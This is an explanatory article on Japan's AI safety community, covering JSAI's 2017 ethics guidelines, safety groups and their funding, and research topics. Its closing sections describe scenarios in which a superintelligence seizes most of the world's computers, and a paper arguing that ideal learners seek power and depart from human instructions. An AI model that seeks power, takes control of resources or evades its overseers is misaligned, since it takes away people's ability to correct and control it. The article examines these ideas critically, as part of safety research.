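# The AI Safety and Alignment Research Community in Japan

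## What is AI alignment, and what did Japan's AI society say about safety in 2017?

Japan has a small community of researchers and volunteers who work to make advanced AI safe. It includes university scientists, a few companies, and non-profits such as the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main academic society for AI, approved ethics guidelines in 2017 that form part of the community's background.

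AI alignment is research on making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. It is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harms from AI, which range from toxic chatbot answers to loss of human control. A system's goals can differ from what its developers want because they usually train it on a measurable stand-in. For instance, a chatbot trained to win high ratings from users may learn to flatter them.

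An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. People who see AI as an existential risk often worry about a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours, because we might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

JSAI's guidelines cover threats to human safety, control over AI and, in the last article, the conduct of AI itself. The words "alignment", "superintelligence" and "existential risk" do not appear in them.

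### The ethics committee

JSAI's ethics committee resulted from a controversy over the cover of its journal. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (James Wright, 2023) describes what happened, drawing partly on an earlier book by Jennifer Robertson. The journal's editorial board held a cover design competition for members, and the winning picture showed a humanoid maid in the form of a young woman, holding a broom and a book. Many people called it blatantly sexist. Critics on social media also pointed out that men overwhelmingly dominated the society and its leadership. Arisa Ema, a JSAI member who studies the place of science and technology in society, then lobbied successfully for an ethics committee, which JSAI set up in 2014.

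JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), a set of slides from June 2016, lists nine members. Six came from universities and research institutes: Toyoaki Nishida, Koichi Hori, Hideaki Takeda, Hiromitsu Hattori, Yutaka Matsuo and Ema. The other three were the science-fiction and fantasy writer Satoshi Hase, the science writer Katsue Nagakura and Makoto Shiono of the consulting firm IGPI. (Wright gives a different novelist, Taiyo Fujii, possibly from another year's line-up.)

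According to the slides, the committee wanted a code of ethics for researchers partly because it would give people something concrete to debate. Its members could not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant, and forecasts of progress varied widely. AI was also booming, and they feared that somebody outside the field would put out "three principles of AI" without much thought, as a political or marketing tool.

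JSAI published the draft on 7 June 2016 and posted replies to comments from its annual meeting on 30 June. Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the committee, described the rest of the process in a statement dated 28 February 2017 (Matsuo, 2017). The committee also took comments online, from ethics specialists and from the journal's editorial committee. It finished a new version in December 2016, and JSAI's board approved it in 2017. JSAI (2017) released an English version on 3 May.

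### What the guidelines ask of researchers

The first eight articles concern JSAI's members, and the ninth concerns AI. Members are to contribute to humanity (Article 1), obey the law and never use AI with intent to harm (2), respect privacy (3), be fair (4), attend to safety and control (5), be honest about the limits of their systems (6), check the results of their work and warn of dangers (7), and talk with society while improving their own skills (8).

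Articles 1, 5 and 7 bear most directly on safety, but how demanding they are varies by version. In Article 1 of the draft, JSAI's *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016), researchers "must" eliminate threats to human safety when they design, develop and operate AI. In the final Japanese text, JSAI's *人工知能学会 倫理指針*, and a Korean translation on the society's website, JSAI's *일본인공지능학회 윤리지침* (2017), members "strive" to eliminate them. In the English version, JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, members "need to" eliminate them, which is close to the draft.

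The Japanese text is the better guide to what members took on, since JSAI announced the board's approval of it two months before the English appeared. The difference matters in practice. A researcher who must eliminate a threat but can't would seem bound to stop, while one who must only strive to eliminate it can carry on in good conscience. Nobody can promise to eliminate every threat, though, so the softer verb may be the more honest choice. The English is weaker on another point, because it has only "human safety" where the Japanese refers to the safety of *jinrui*, humankind as a whole. The Japanese wording could cover extinction, though that doesn't make Article 1 a clause about it.

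Under Article 5, members recognise their responsibility for the safety of AI and for controlling it, and they keep safety, controllability and any necessary confidentiality in mind during development and use. They also strive to give users suitable information and warnings. The article's Japanese heading means "safety", although the English heading is "Security". None of the draft's ten articles corresponds to Article 5. The committee did not define control or say when a member should stop work because control was in doubt.

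Researchers in Japan disagreed at the time about whether such control was possible. One of Wright's interviewees helped draft principles for a government conference that drew on JSAI's ethics committee to set its agenda. The interviewee recalled that computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars insisted that humans must control it. The group settled on abstract wording that both sides could accept.

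Article 7 contains the firmest duty in the final text. Members must verify the results of the AI they have developed and warn society about potential dangers. The committee kept the draft's "must" here but softened the duties around misuse. The draft required a researcher who found someone misusing AI to demand an explanation and, if the answer was not good enough, take measures to prevent the misuse. In the final Japanese, members "strive" to take such measures. The draft also ruled out any harm to people who discover or report misuse, but the final text only asks members to "strive" to see that these people do not suffer for it. The English uses "shall", which suggests firmer protection for whistleblowers than the Japanese offers.

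| Subject | Draft, June 2016 | Final Japanese, February 2017 | English, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to human safety | Researchers must eliminate them | Members strive to eliminate them | Members "need to eliminate" them |
| Control over AI | No article | Members recognise their responsibility and keep controllability in mind | Members acknowledge their responsibility for "keeping AI under control" |
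| Potential dangers | Researchers must warn society | Members must warn society | Members must warn "all of society" |
| Misuse | Researchers must prevent it if the user cannot justify it | Members strive to prevent it | Members "will put in efforts" to prevent it |
| People who report misuse | They must not suffer for it | Members strive to see that they do not suffer for it | They "shall" suffer no loss |

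The draft was meant for everyone who researches or develops AI, and they were to pledge to follow it. The final text covers only JSAI's members, who "try" to act with it as their guide. The committee also removed a passage saying that researchers who harmed others by accident should repair the damage, or at least reduce it.

The change to the preamble matters more for alignment. In the draft, the committee wrote that AI, because it is general-purpose and potentially autonomous, could affect humanity in areas its developers could not foresee, and that research could be harmful whether or not anyone intended it. The final preamble mentions only abuse and misuse. Alignment research is mostly about unintended harm, so the draft preamble was closer to it, even though the draft had no article on control.

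The committee also changed its attitude to the public. Under Article 6 of the draft, headed "Enlightenment of society", researchers were to teach people what AI could and could not do and, where society had the wrong idea, to argue for what they believed was right. Under Article 8 of the final version, members accept that society holds many views, learn from them earnestly and keep up a dialogue. Matsuo does not explain which comments led to which edits, but this change is consistent with the months the committee had just spent collecting other people's opinions.

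### Article 9

In English, Article 9 is a single sentence: AI "must abide by the policies described above in the same manner as" JSAI's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". The Japanese heading describes this as a request, or call, for AI to observe ethics, and the Japanese sentence requires AI to *be able to* comply on a par with JSAI's members if it is to join society. Both versions make compliance a condition of joining society, so the article doesn't cover an AI that nobody thinks of as a member, however powerful it is.

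The draft had no such article. Only its article on privacy hinted at the idea, by requiring both researchers and "systems containing AI" to respect other people's privacy.

Matsuo gave several reasons for the addition. One was that the guidelines apply to what researchers make under them as well as to the researchers, which the committee called their reflexive nature. Matsuo compared this to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are built into his fictional robots and forbid them to harm or disobey humans. Matsuo also thought that people who grew up with Japanese pop culture characters such as Astro Boy, a robot boy, and Doraemon, a robot cat, could easily imagine AI as a member of society. Another reason was the debate in the European Union over whether to give robots legal personhood. The committee had not settled what membership or compliance would mean for an AI, and it wanted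 the article to start that discussion.

In June 2016 the committee worried about outsiders issuing three principles of AI, but by February 2017 it was itself citing Asimov.

JSAI took the question to an open session at its annual meeting on 24 May 2017. About half the audience came from outside the society. JSAI's report of the session has Ema dividing the subject into three categories:

- Research ethics is about the social responsibility and misconduct of researchers, and applies to any science.
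- AI ethics covers the principles for developing AI, and its social, legal and economic effects.
- Ethical AI means AI that itself acts morally.

Ema placed most of JSAI's guidelines under research ethics, and Matsuo noted that Article 9 belonged under ethical AI. Matsuo added that the technology was "not yet present", but that high-level AI should follow the guidelines once it existed. The session also included video messages about two foreign documents, *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineers' association IEEE and the Asilomar AI Principles from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Ema classed both as mainly AI ethics, with some ethical AI. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out a month before JSAI's guidelines, mention value alignment and existential risks by name.

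Some of the guidelines an AI would have to follow under Article 9 are fairly easy to apply to a machine. One can check whether a system leaks personal data, breaks the law or makes false claims about its own abilities. Other parts are harder to interpret. Article 2 depends on the intention to harm, and it's unclear what would count as an intention in a machine. Under Article 8, members always strive to improve themselves. For a human professional that means study, but an AI that kept increasing its own abilities is one of the things safety researchers fear.

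Articles 5 and 7 could also conflict. An AI that took Article 7 literally would warn the public of a danger even if its operators had told it not to, and such an AI would be hard to call controllable. Unlike Asimov, who ranked his laws so that one overrode another, the committee did not rank its articles. It had little need to for human members, who can use their judgement.

Article 9 and alignment both concern the conduct of the AI as well as that of its makers, and both hold the AI to a standard that humans set, preferably before anyone builds the system. The differences seem larger to me than the similarities when I consider who has to do the work.

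Article 9 is worded as a duty of the AI itself, whereas alignment researchers hold developers responsible for finding a training method that works and a way to check that it worked. The article doesn't specify a method, a test or anyone to judge the result. JSAI's standard is also different because it is a code of professional conduct, which an AI might follow exactly while pursuing goals that nobody wanted, or follow only while people were watching.

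Wright notes that two later sets of guidelines from the same government conference overlap with JSAI's on privacy, security, fairness and accountability, but leave out JSAI's idea that AI itself should follow the principles.

### The charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means adopting ethical principles for show, often to put off regulation. Wright argues that Japan's national approach to AI ethics does this, and gives JSAI's guidelines as the first example. JSAI's committee was formed because of a scandal about sexism, yet the final text does not mention sexism or gender. Matsuo's statement presented the guidelines largely as reassurance, and quoted Professor Shun Tutiya as saying that people should know researchers "are not mad scientists". JSAI had no immediate plan to check papers or projects against the guidelines. Wright also argues that rules for future AI inspired by science fiction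 require nothing of today's researchers and draw attention away from present harms.

The charge about gender is well supported, and the draft strengthens it. Article 3 of the draft forbade discrimination by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability. The committee removed the word "sex" from the final version, where Article 4 covers discrimination only in general terms.

The point about enforcement is weaker. The committee said it aimed to open a dialogue with the public, and Matsuo wrote that the guidelines were not meant to be put into practice immediately. The committee would review the text if most members and most of the public wanted a practical process. Because the organisation admitted it had no checks, it was not quite pretending to be bound by any. But this reply only works if the dialogue eventually produces results.

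Some of the committee's later work addresses what the guidelines left out. In December 2019, JSAI announced a statement on machine learning and fairness, along with a symposium. JSAI's *【開催報告】シンポジウム「AI研究コミュニティのダイバーシティ＆インクルージョン」* (2021) reports on a symposium about diversity and inclusion among AI researchers. Under *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Anti-Harassment Policy* (undated), harassment includes the use of sexually offensive images in public spaces. The board forms a committee to consider each case, which is a more definite procedure than anything in the 2017 guidelines.

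A milder criticism came from within the field. In *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What We Should Do as AI Researchers"), Hiroshi Maruyama accepted JSAI's guidelines as universal principles but thought other duties more urgent. Maruyama argued that researchers should describe the technology accurately, "fear appropriately" by thinking harder about real threats on the basis of a correct understanding, and face the uncomfortable questions their work raises.

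JSAI does not appear to have revised the guidelines. Under the final text, the committee can meet to interpret or review the articles, with the board's approval. But JSAI's notices from August 2018 to the end of 2019 and from August 2021 to June 2026 include no revision. The committee published a message on large generative models in April 2023 and a set of proposals for the society's fortieth anniversary in June 2026.

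## Which groups work on AI safety in Japan, and how are they funded?

Most people who work on AI safety in Japan do it unpaid. The government has an institute with a large budget, and a few companies pay staff to work on it. The non-profits and research groups have very little money, and nearly all of them started in 2023 or later.

Two of ALIGN's leaders came from the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, an older non-profit that began in 2015. Its chairperson, Hiroshi Yamakawa, became a director of ALIGN, and another member, Koichi Takahashi, became ALIGN's chair. The initiative promotes the development of general-purpose AI modelled on the brain, so it isn't a safety group in the narrow sense. Japanese academics also began meeting in about 2015 to discuss AI and society. Takahashi (2024) recalled in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* that these discussions mostly concerned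 immediate problems such as bias, privacy and false content.

Esa Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* (August 2026) dates the first AI safety gatherings to 2018. They became much more regular after AI Safety Tokyo (AI Safety 東京), where Koskinen is volunteer director, started in January 2023. The group's website describes its weekly seminar as a reading group, or *benkyōkai*, but the seminars are now monthly. The group also works on governance and conferences. Its members include software engineers, academics, a technology lawyer and a podcaster.

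### The Japan AI Alignment Conference

Conjecture, a London alignment company, and Araya, a Tokyo AI and neuroscience company, hosted the first Japan AI Alignment Conference (JAC2023) in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. Ryota Kanai, who founded and leads Araya, co-organised the event. The two companies met for an hour a week for three months. Conjecture invited the Western participants, and Araya invited the Japanese ones. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, covered the event's costs and some people's travel.

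In their announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, the hosts Conjecture and Araya said they wanted to explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers and to show Western researchers some different ideas from Japan. Their published programme gave the first day to shared background, with introductions to alignment and to Japanese safety research, and a conversation between Kanai and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. On the second day, participants including Yamakawa and Kanai gave talks, and then the group discussed research proposals, careers and funding.

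The hosts of the Japan AI Alignment Conference had planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part (27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online), and the hosts had to turn others away. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that 91% of survey respondents would recommend the conference to a friend. Nearly all the respondents from Japan said they knew more about alignment afterwards. Western participants tended to find the conference less useful, and one said it had not helped at all.

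A survey like this mostly measures whether people enjoyed themselves, and Conjecture did not report how many answered. The organisers acknowledged several weaknesses. They had not assessed participants' ability beforehand, and some "didn't appear very skilled". Some interested people missed the event because it clashed with another at RIKEN, the national research institute. The introductory talk was too fast and technical, and language and cultural differences added to the difficulty. People who already knew the subject had probably not advanced their research. Some participants left unsure where they could find funding, which remains the community's main complaint.

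Anneke Pogarell and Moon Nagai, who organised for the Centre for Effective Altruism, set up a Slack channel with other participants, and it soon had nearly 150 members. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time, and Conjecture was in talks with two more researchers about projects. As a middling outcome, Conjecture had hoped to meet two or three sharp researchers eager to work on alignment, and the early results roughly matched that.

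Conjecture thought this evidence fitted two possible futures. In "World A", a few bright students and companies would talk about alignment, but the conversation might not grow or contribute ideas to the field. In "World B", the conversation would grow and lead to valuable research or debate.

The community's growth since the conference fits World B better. Koskinen counts about 80 events related to AI safety in the past year, and several new organisations. Two of the speakers, Kanai and Yamakawa, later helped lead ALIGN. The conference can't account for all of this growth, because AI Safety Tokyo had started two months earlier and public interest in AI was rising everywhere in 2023. Paid work has also not grown much as more people have joined, so the community is still somewhat fragile, as in World A.

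### The AI Alignment Network

ALIGN is the group with the closest ties to Japanese academia. Its chair, Takahashi, is a project professor at Keio University and leads a laboratory at RIKEN. Kanai co-founded ALIGN. In June 2024 the other directors were Yamakawa, Ippei Fujisawa of Araya and Yusuke Hayashi of the company Digital Design. Ryuichi Maruyama was provisional chief operating officer, and Dan Hendrycks of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety was an external adviser. Hayashi (2025) still listed Takahashi, Kanai, Fujisawa and Yamakawa as members a year later.

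ALIGN was active by June 2024 and held its public launch in September. Takahashi's slides, dated 30 June 2024, describe webinars and study groups that ALIGN had already run, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run the American research training programme MATS, gave a talk to its members that month. The slides also announced a flagship event for 9 September, and Kadoi, a member of the community, wrote about a symposium around that time to celebrate ALIGN's establishment. The slides list ALIGN as established in September 2024, which may be the planned launch date or a mistake.

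ALIGN does AI safety research, builds a community and explains the subject to the public. By mid-2024 it had about 100 active members on Slack, most of them volunteers. It had held study groups on topics such as AI governance and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It had also run a contest with JSAI, the society that issued the 2017 guidelines, for scenarios of a future with superintelligence.

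Takahashi wanted ALIGN to make alignment and safety "a normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration in Japan" within the following 18 months, which ended around the end of 2025. This was an ambitious goal for a group of volunteers, and ALIGN seems to have missed it. Koskinen wrote in August 2026 that existential risks from AI were still almost unheard of among politicians and the public.

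ALIGN holds monthly panel talks and tries to interest researchers in AI safety. On 1 January 2026 it opened the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which organises work on lasting coexistence between humans and AI. Donations are one source of income. On its *Donation* page, the chapter asks supporters to give through ALIGN and earmark the money for the chapter.

### TAIS and the newer groups

AI Safety Tokyo took over the annual conference after JAC2023 and hosted the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the conference moved to England, where the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research, a Tokyo company, hosted it. Koskinen sees the move as a compliment to the conference but a failure for Tokyo, which lacked the funding to keep it.

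Like the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, Noeon is trying to build general-purpose AI, a kind of system that others in the community fear. Noeon wants people to be able to inspect its system's reasoning. Its chief executive, Andrei Krutikov, and two other people from the company appear on AI Safety Tokyo's list of members and guests.

Of the other newer groups, Shiba AI Lab does technical research, AGI Hub addresses the general public, and TARA Tokyo is the local branch of a training programme that runs across Asia and the Pacific. TARA teaches ARENA, a practical course in technical AI safety, on Saturdays over 14 weeks. Koskinen estimates the groups' size and income as follows.

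| Group | People | Money | Current work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research, including work presented at the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Theory, practical research and governance |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, governance work and conferences |
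| ALIGN | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks and outreach to researchers |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month, for one employee | Public awareness and debate about existential risk |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | Enough for about half a full-time post | The ARENA course |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none | Student chapters, hackathons, translations and events |

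These figures add up to a little over 100 people, but some probably belong to more than one group. Koskinen expects the groups to have a combined equivalent of 2.5 full-time paid posts in 2027 without new funding.

### The case for more money

Koskinen spent about 120 hours on these estimates, checked them with other people in the community and published the spreadsheet. However, Koskinen is an interested party and acknowledges that AI Safety Tokyo would be among the groups to benefit.

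Excluding the government's institute, the groups have a funding gap of $2.1 million for 2027. This is the difference between the budgets they expect and the budgets with which Koskinen thinks they would do their best work. Filling the gap would raise the number of full-time posts from 2.5 to 44, most of them for researchers.

Koskinen also argues that researchers cost less to employ in Japan. A mid-career researcher there earns about ¥6.5 million ($40,000) a year, and taxes, insurance and other costs add about 50%, for a total of $60,000. Entry-level research jobs in AI safety elsewhere, mainly in the US, pay $80,000 to $110,000. Adding 30% brings the employer's total to $104,000 to $143,000, about 1.7 to 2.4 times the Japanese figure. Koskinen gives the range as 1.8 to 2.3 times.

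The comparison understates the saving in one respect, because it sets mid-career pay in Japan against entry-level pay abroad. It may overstate the saving in others. People who can do this research could often earn more than the average researcher at a technology company, and Koskinen mentions some who prefer jobs at such companies for their security. The comparison also depends on a weak yen, at about 162 to the dollar. At 130 to the dollar, the same Japanese researcher would cost $75,000, and the American employer would pay only 1.4 to 1.9 times as much.

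The budget looks tight even by Koskinen's own figures. It provides $2.1 million for 41.5 additional posts, or about $51,000 each, which is less than the $60,000 a mid-career researcher costs. The plan therefore seems to need some junior or part-year staff.

People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and won only tiny sums for venue fees. Many others never apply. Getting a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours of work, and applicants may have to try ten or more funders. Some researchers know of only one or two foreign funders, or none, and visa, tax or banking rules prevent others from accepting foreign money. Koskinen admits that some applicants' plans are not clear enough, so the rejections don't show that funders are neglecting Japan. Research grants, when awarded, have usually lasted only six to twelve months.

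Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent safety research for around six months, and left the field when they could not get funding. Koskinen has talked to roughly a third of the community, so the true number might be two to four times higher. This estimate is rough because people who struggle for money may be especially likely to talk to an organiser. Even a dozen is a serious loss for a community of this size, particularly as some had completed programmes such as MATS.

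The proposed remedy is a Japanese non-profit that would raise money abroad and pass it on. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. If each applies once to the non-profit instead, and it applies to the five funders, the total is 25. This would save a lot of time and help people who can't accept foreign grants directly. It would also concentrate the risk, since a funder that turned down the non-profit would in effect turn down everybody.

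In 2024, Kidd similarly advised ALIGN to run courses in Japanese, open a shared office and sponsor researchers. The courses have started, and volunteers are working on a physical hub in Tokyo. Sponsoring researchers, the most expensive of the three, has hardly begun.

### Why the government's money does not reach non-profits

The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has far more money than all these groups combined. The government set it up in February 2024 inside IPA, an IT agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). According to J-AISI (2026), twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part.

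Koskinen puts AISI's budget at $56 million, and government papers support the figure. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) ("Directions for Strengthening AISI: Draft") lists ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion from the fiscal 2025 one, a 23-fold increase. The institute had 31 staff, including people who also held posts at organizations such as IPA and RIKEN, while its British counterpart had about 200. The Cabinet Office plans for 60 staff within about a year and 100 within three, and the prime minister has asked for 200 eventually. But the $56 million is a poor guide to what the institute can spend every year, because supplementary budgets are one-off sums and officials were still looking for a stable source of income in April 2026.

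METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) ("Promoting a Fundamental Strengthening of AISI") describes how the new money is distributed. The Cabinet Office transfers it to METI, METI gives it to IPA for AISI, and AISI commissions private companies to make specified products, such as guides to AI agents, test datasets and evaluation software. One chart in the plan refers to "private companies and others", so a non-profit could perhaps bid for a contract, but it would have to deliver what AISI ordered and could not ask for a salary to pursue its own research.

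The institute has no grant programme. Koskinen adds that its payment and reporting rules make small contracts unattractive, and that its staff are too busy to change this. Research on existential risk is also not an obvious way to meet the government's aims. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and METI expects the new tools to increase private investment.

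The institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, also holds a senior post at Sompo Holdings, an insurance group, so she is not an example of Koskinen's claim that many of the institute's leaders are still executives at large technology companies. The Cabinet Office is nearly as critical of the institute's abilities as Koskinen is. It found that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or test models itself, and had mostly produced guides for companies. The new budget is meant to correct that. The institute also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, according to its *活動(International)* page.

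### Money or strategy?

A research engineer at a Tokyo startup wrote a reply to Koskinen, *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* (2026). The startup has a contract with Japan AISI and the Cabinet Office to build an environment for testing advanced models. The engineer also does research with Shiba AI Lab and teaches ARENA in Tokyo. So the institute's money reaches at least one member of the community, but through a company.

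The engineer thinks Japan needs a "field strategy" before it needs capital. This would mean choosing a research speciality that suits the country, defending it with real results and changing course as the field develops. Singapore chose the verification of AI systems, and FAR.AI, an American safety research group, opened its first foreign office there in July 2026. In the Philippines, independent researchers have advised legislators on an AI bill. South Korea's safety institute tests the models in a national competition every six months. The engineer argues that Japan has no comparable speciality, so talented people have no clear career to move there for, whatever the salary.

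The examples are suggestive, but the engineer gives no budgets for the groups in Singapore and the Philippines. Those groups may have had a better strategy, more money or both. The engineer also concedes that Singapore's policy may not be what attracted FAR.AI.

The engineer directs most of the criticism at the government, where it is strongest. Japan AISI now has money, and the Cabinet Office itself admits that the institute has failed to coordinate the national research institutes. One commenter in the Cabinet Office's consultations said that Japan had nowhere to discuss its international position on AI. The government has a three-year plan, but it covers topics as varied as hospital AI, robots, copyright and chemical weapons, which is too broad to be a speciality.

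The engineer's claim that capital "won't change anything at all" without a strategy is too strong when applied to the non-profits. Koskinen's contacts left because nobody would pay them. Developing a strategy and winning over officials also takes months, and Koskinen knows nobody willing to do that lobbying unpaid.

Koskinen's proposal is still open to the engineer's objection, because Koskinen makes a better case for the number of researchers than for what they should study. If the money fell short, Koskinen would cut two research grants first and protect the wider mix of projects. A funder could reasonably want to see a research agenda before paying for 44 posts.

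Starting with less money might answer both of them. Koskinen estimates that $426,000 would remove the groups' worst bottlenecks, but expects it to achieve less per dollar and make people less hopeful about later funding. The money would still pay for some of the planning that the engineer wants, and would show whether researchers stay in Japan once they have a salary.

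## What do Japanese safety and alignment researchers study?

Researchers in Japan work on problems that range from harmful chatbot answers to life alongside a superintelligence. Takahashi, ALIGN's chair, sorts these problems into four areas, based on whether they concern today's AI or more capable future AI, and whether they concern single models or whole societies.

| | Today's AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
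| Single models | Matching AI to what its developers and users intend, and preventing harm and misuse | Controlling more capable and autonomous AI, and aligning its behaviour with human values |
| Whole societies | Making a society of humans and AI harmonious | Doing the same once society includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's |

Takahashi included societies because AI does not work in isolation. For example, trading programs that each follow their owners' instructions can still crash a market together.

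Most of the projects Takahashi listed for ALIGN in 2024 are about future AI, and several are about whole societies. The government also funds some work on societies through the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which has a research area on cooperation between many people and many AIs, led by Kiyoshi Izumi of the University of Tokyo. JST mentions the loss of human control among its concerns.

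### Making today's models safer

At the National Institute of Informatics, Satoshi Sekine leads research on the safety of Japanese language models. Sekine and colleagues wrote AnswerCarefully, a set of 1,800 questions that call for caution, each with a suitable answer. They wrote the questions by hand for Japan instead of translating an English set. Training a Japanese model on these examples made its answers safer without making its general answers less useful. A related project, JAI-Trust, develops benchmarks and has been under Japan AISI since 2026.

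ALIGN's interpretability project also concerns single models. It uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The theory's learning coefficient roughly measures how complex a model effectively is. According to Takahashi, the researchers calculate this number at each step of training and look for when the model learns a new structure in its data. This could help developers find when a model learned an unwanted ability. The project also aims to identify the ability, but a single number for the whole model seems less likely to show that.

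### Takahashi's four futures

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes four ways advanced AI could develop. It is a translation of a paper Takahashi presented at JSAI's annual conference in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

- **Singleton:** one superintelligence improves itself until it has an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.
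- **Multipolar:** a singleton is technically possible, but treaties or rivalry between AIs prevent one, at least for a time.
- **Ecosystem:** technical limits prevent a singleton. Many AIs depend on each other, and people depend on them so heavily that nobody can switch them off, as with the power grid.
- **Upper bound:** AI designed by humans never reaches human-level ability and cannot act without instructions.

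Takahashi identifies six constraints that could decide between them, all of which a singleton would have to overcome or avoid. An AI might be unable to act autonomously or to redesign itself. It might need too much energy, or too much time to develop and test new hardware. It might also fail to predict better than its rivals, or react too slowly because signals cannot travel faster than light.

Energy is a weak barrier to human-level AI. Takahashi estimates that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-15 joules per calculation. The physical minimum for a comparable digital calculation is roughly a thousandth of that. Physics therefore allows a machine to match the brain's computing power with a practical amount of energy, although going far beyond it on conventional computers would take a lot of energy.

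The computation needed to predict a complicated situation often grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. If each further step doubles the computation, an AI with twice its rival's computing power can predict only one step further, so a small lead in intelligence would not be enough to dominate everyone else. But Takahashi adds that an AI could gain a large temporary lead by luck and use it to make itself unbeatable before the others caught up. It could also get around some limits by seizing most of the world's computers.

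Takahashi wanted to find the branch points between scenarios and did not estimate how likely each one was. The upper-bound scenario is much harder to defend now than it was in 2018. Two of the other three are a singleton and a multipolar world, and which of these emerges may depend on whether designers can limit an AI's tendency to acquire resources.

### Would an ideal learner seek power?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) study where such a tendency might come from. The paper is about single future systems, and they presented it at the AGI 2025 conference.

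An agent's *empowerment* is the maximum information that its actions can carry about its future states. In symbols, it is max I(A; S), where A is a sequence of actions, S is the resulting state, and I is their mutual information, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If a robot can reliably reach any one of four rooms, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every action leaves it in the same room, its empowerment is 0 bits. It is also 0 if pressing any of four buttons sends the robot to a random room, because its choice of button makes no difference. Empowerment therefore measures control over outcomes, not just the number of available actions.

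The argument starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each one based on its experience so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do this. A later version, Self-AIXI, replaces exhaustive planning with learning. It predicts its own future actions from a weighted mixture of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and picks the best next action given those predictions. Under suitable conditions, it eventually performs as well as AIXI.

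Hayashi and Takahashi penalize Self-AIXI for any gap between its mixture of policies and the best policy.

They then look for the same gap in *variational empowerment*, an approximation that researchers use because exact empowerment is usually too hard to calculate. The exact version depends on the true probability that the agent took certain actions, given the state it ended up in. The approximation uses a guess at that probability, and a wrong guess lowers the score. If the best policy supplies the true probabilities and the agent's mixture supplies the guess, then:

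*variational empowerment = empowerment − the gap between the two policies, added up over the steps ahead*

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal learner maximises empowerment, and that this often appears as power-seeking.

Most earlier accounts treat power-seeking as instrumental: an agent gathers resources or avoids shutdown because this helps it earn reward later. Hayashi and Takahashi think it can also be intrinsic. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, but one allows more possible actions. An agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment picks the region with more options. If they are right, even an AI scientist that pursued truth out of pure curiosity could try to gain control. Takahashi,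 who developed a robot that searches for better ways to grow retinal cells, has a practical interest in this case.

However, the equation supports a weaker conclusion than Hayashi and Takahashi's. Closing the gap makes the agent's estimate of its empowerment accurate, but does not increase the empowerment itself. For the robot whose every action leaves it in the same room, closing the gap brings variational empowerment to its maximum, which is 0 bits. The equation gives the robot no reason to look for a door. Their objective for Self-AIXI contains the gap but not the empowerment term, so it does not reward the agent for having more options.

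The penalty is also their own generalisation, since the original Self-AIXI gives it a weight of zero. They seem to make a mistake in applying it. With a positive weight, their rule for choosing actions penalises actions that the best policy favours more strongly than the agent does, which would push the agent the wrong way. Their appendix gives the weight as positive in one place and negative in another.

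They make the remaining step to power-seeking with a verbal argument that an agent often needs control over its surroundings to maximise reward. This is plausible, but it is the instrumental explanation again.

Hayashi and Takahashi state three idealised assumptions: the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, it has unlimited computing power and memory, and it can approximate empowerment in practice. They ran no experiments. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Hayashi presented the result more boldly in a July 2025 talk, as a mathematical proof that the most intelligent AI would depart from human instructions and pursue its own objectives. The paper's model contains no human instructions, and in the paper Hayashi and Takahashi warn only that power-seeking "may conflict with human interests". Hayashi concluded that people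 need ways to live with such AI and to contain it when it misbehaves.

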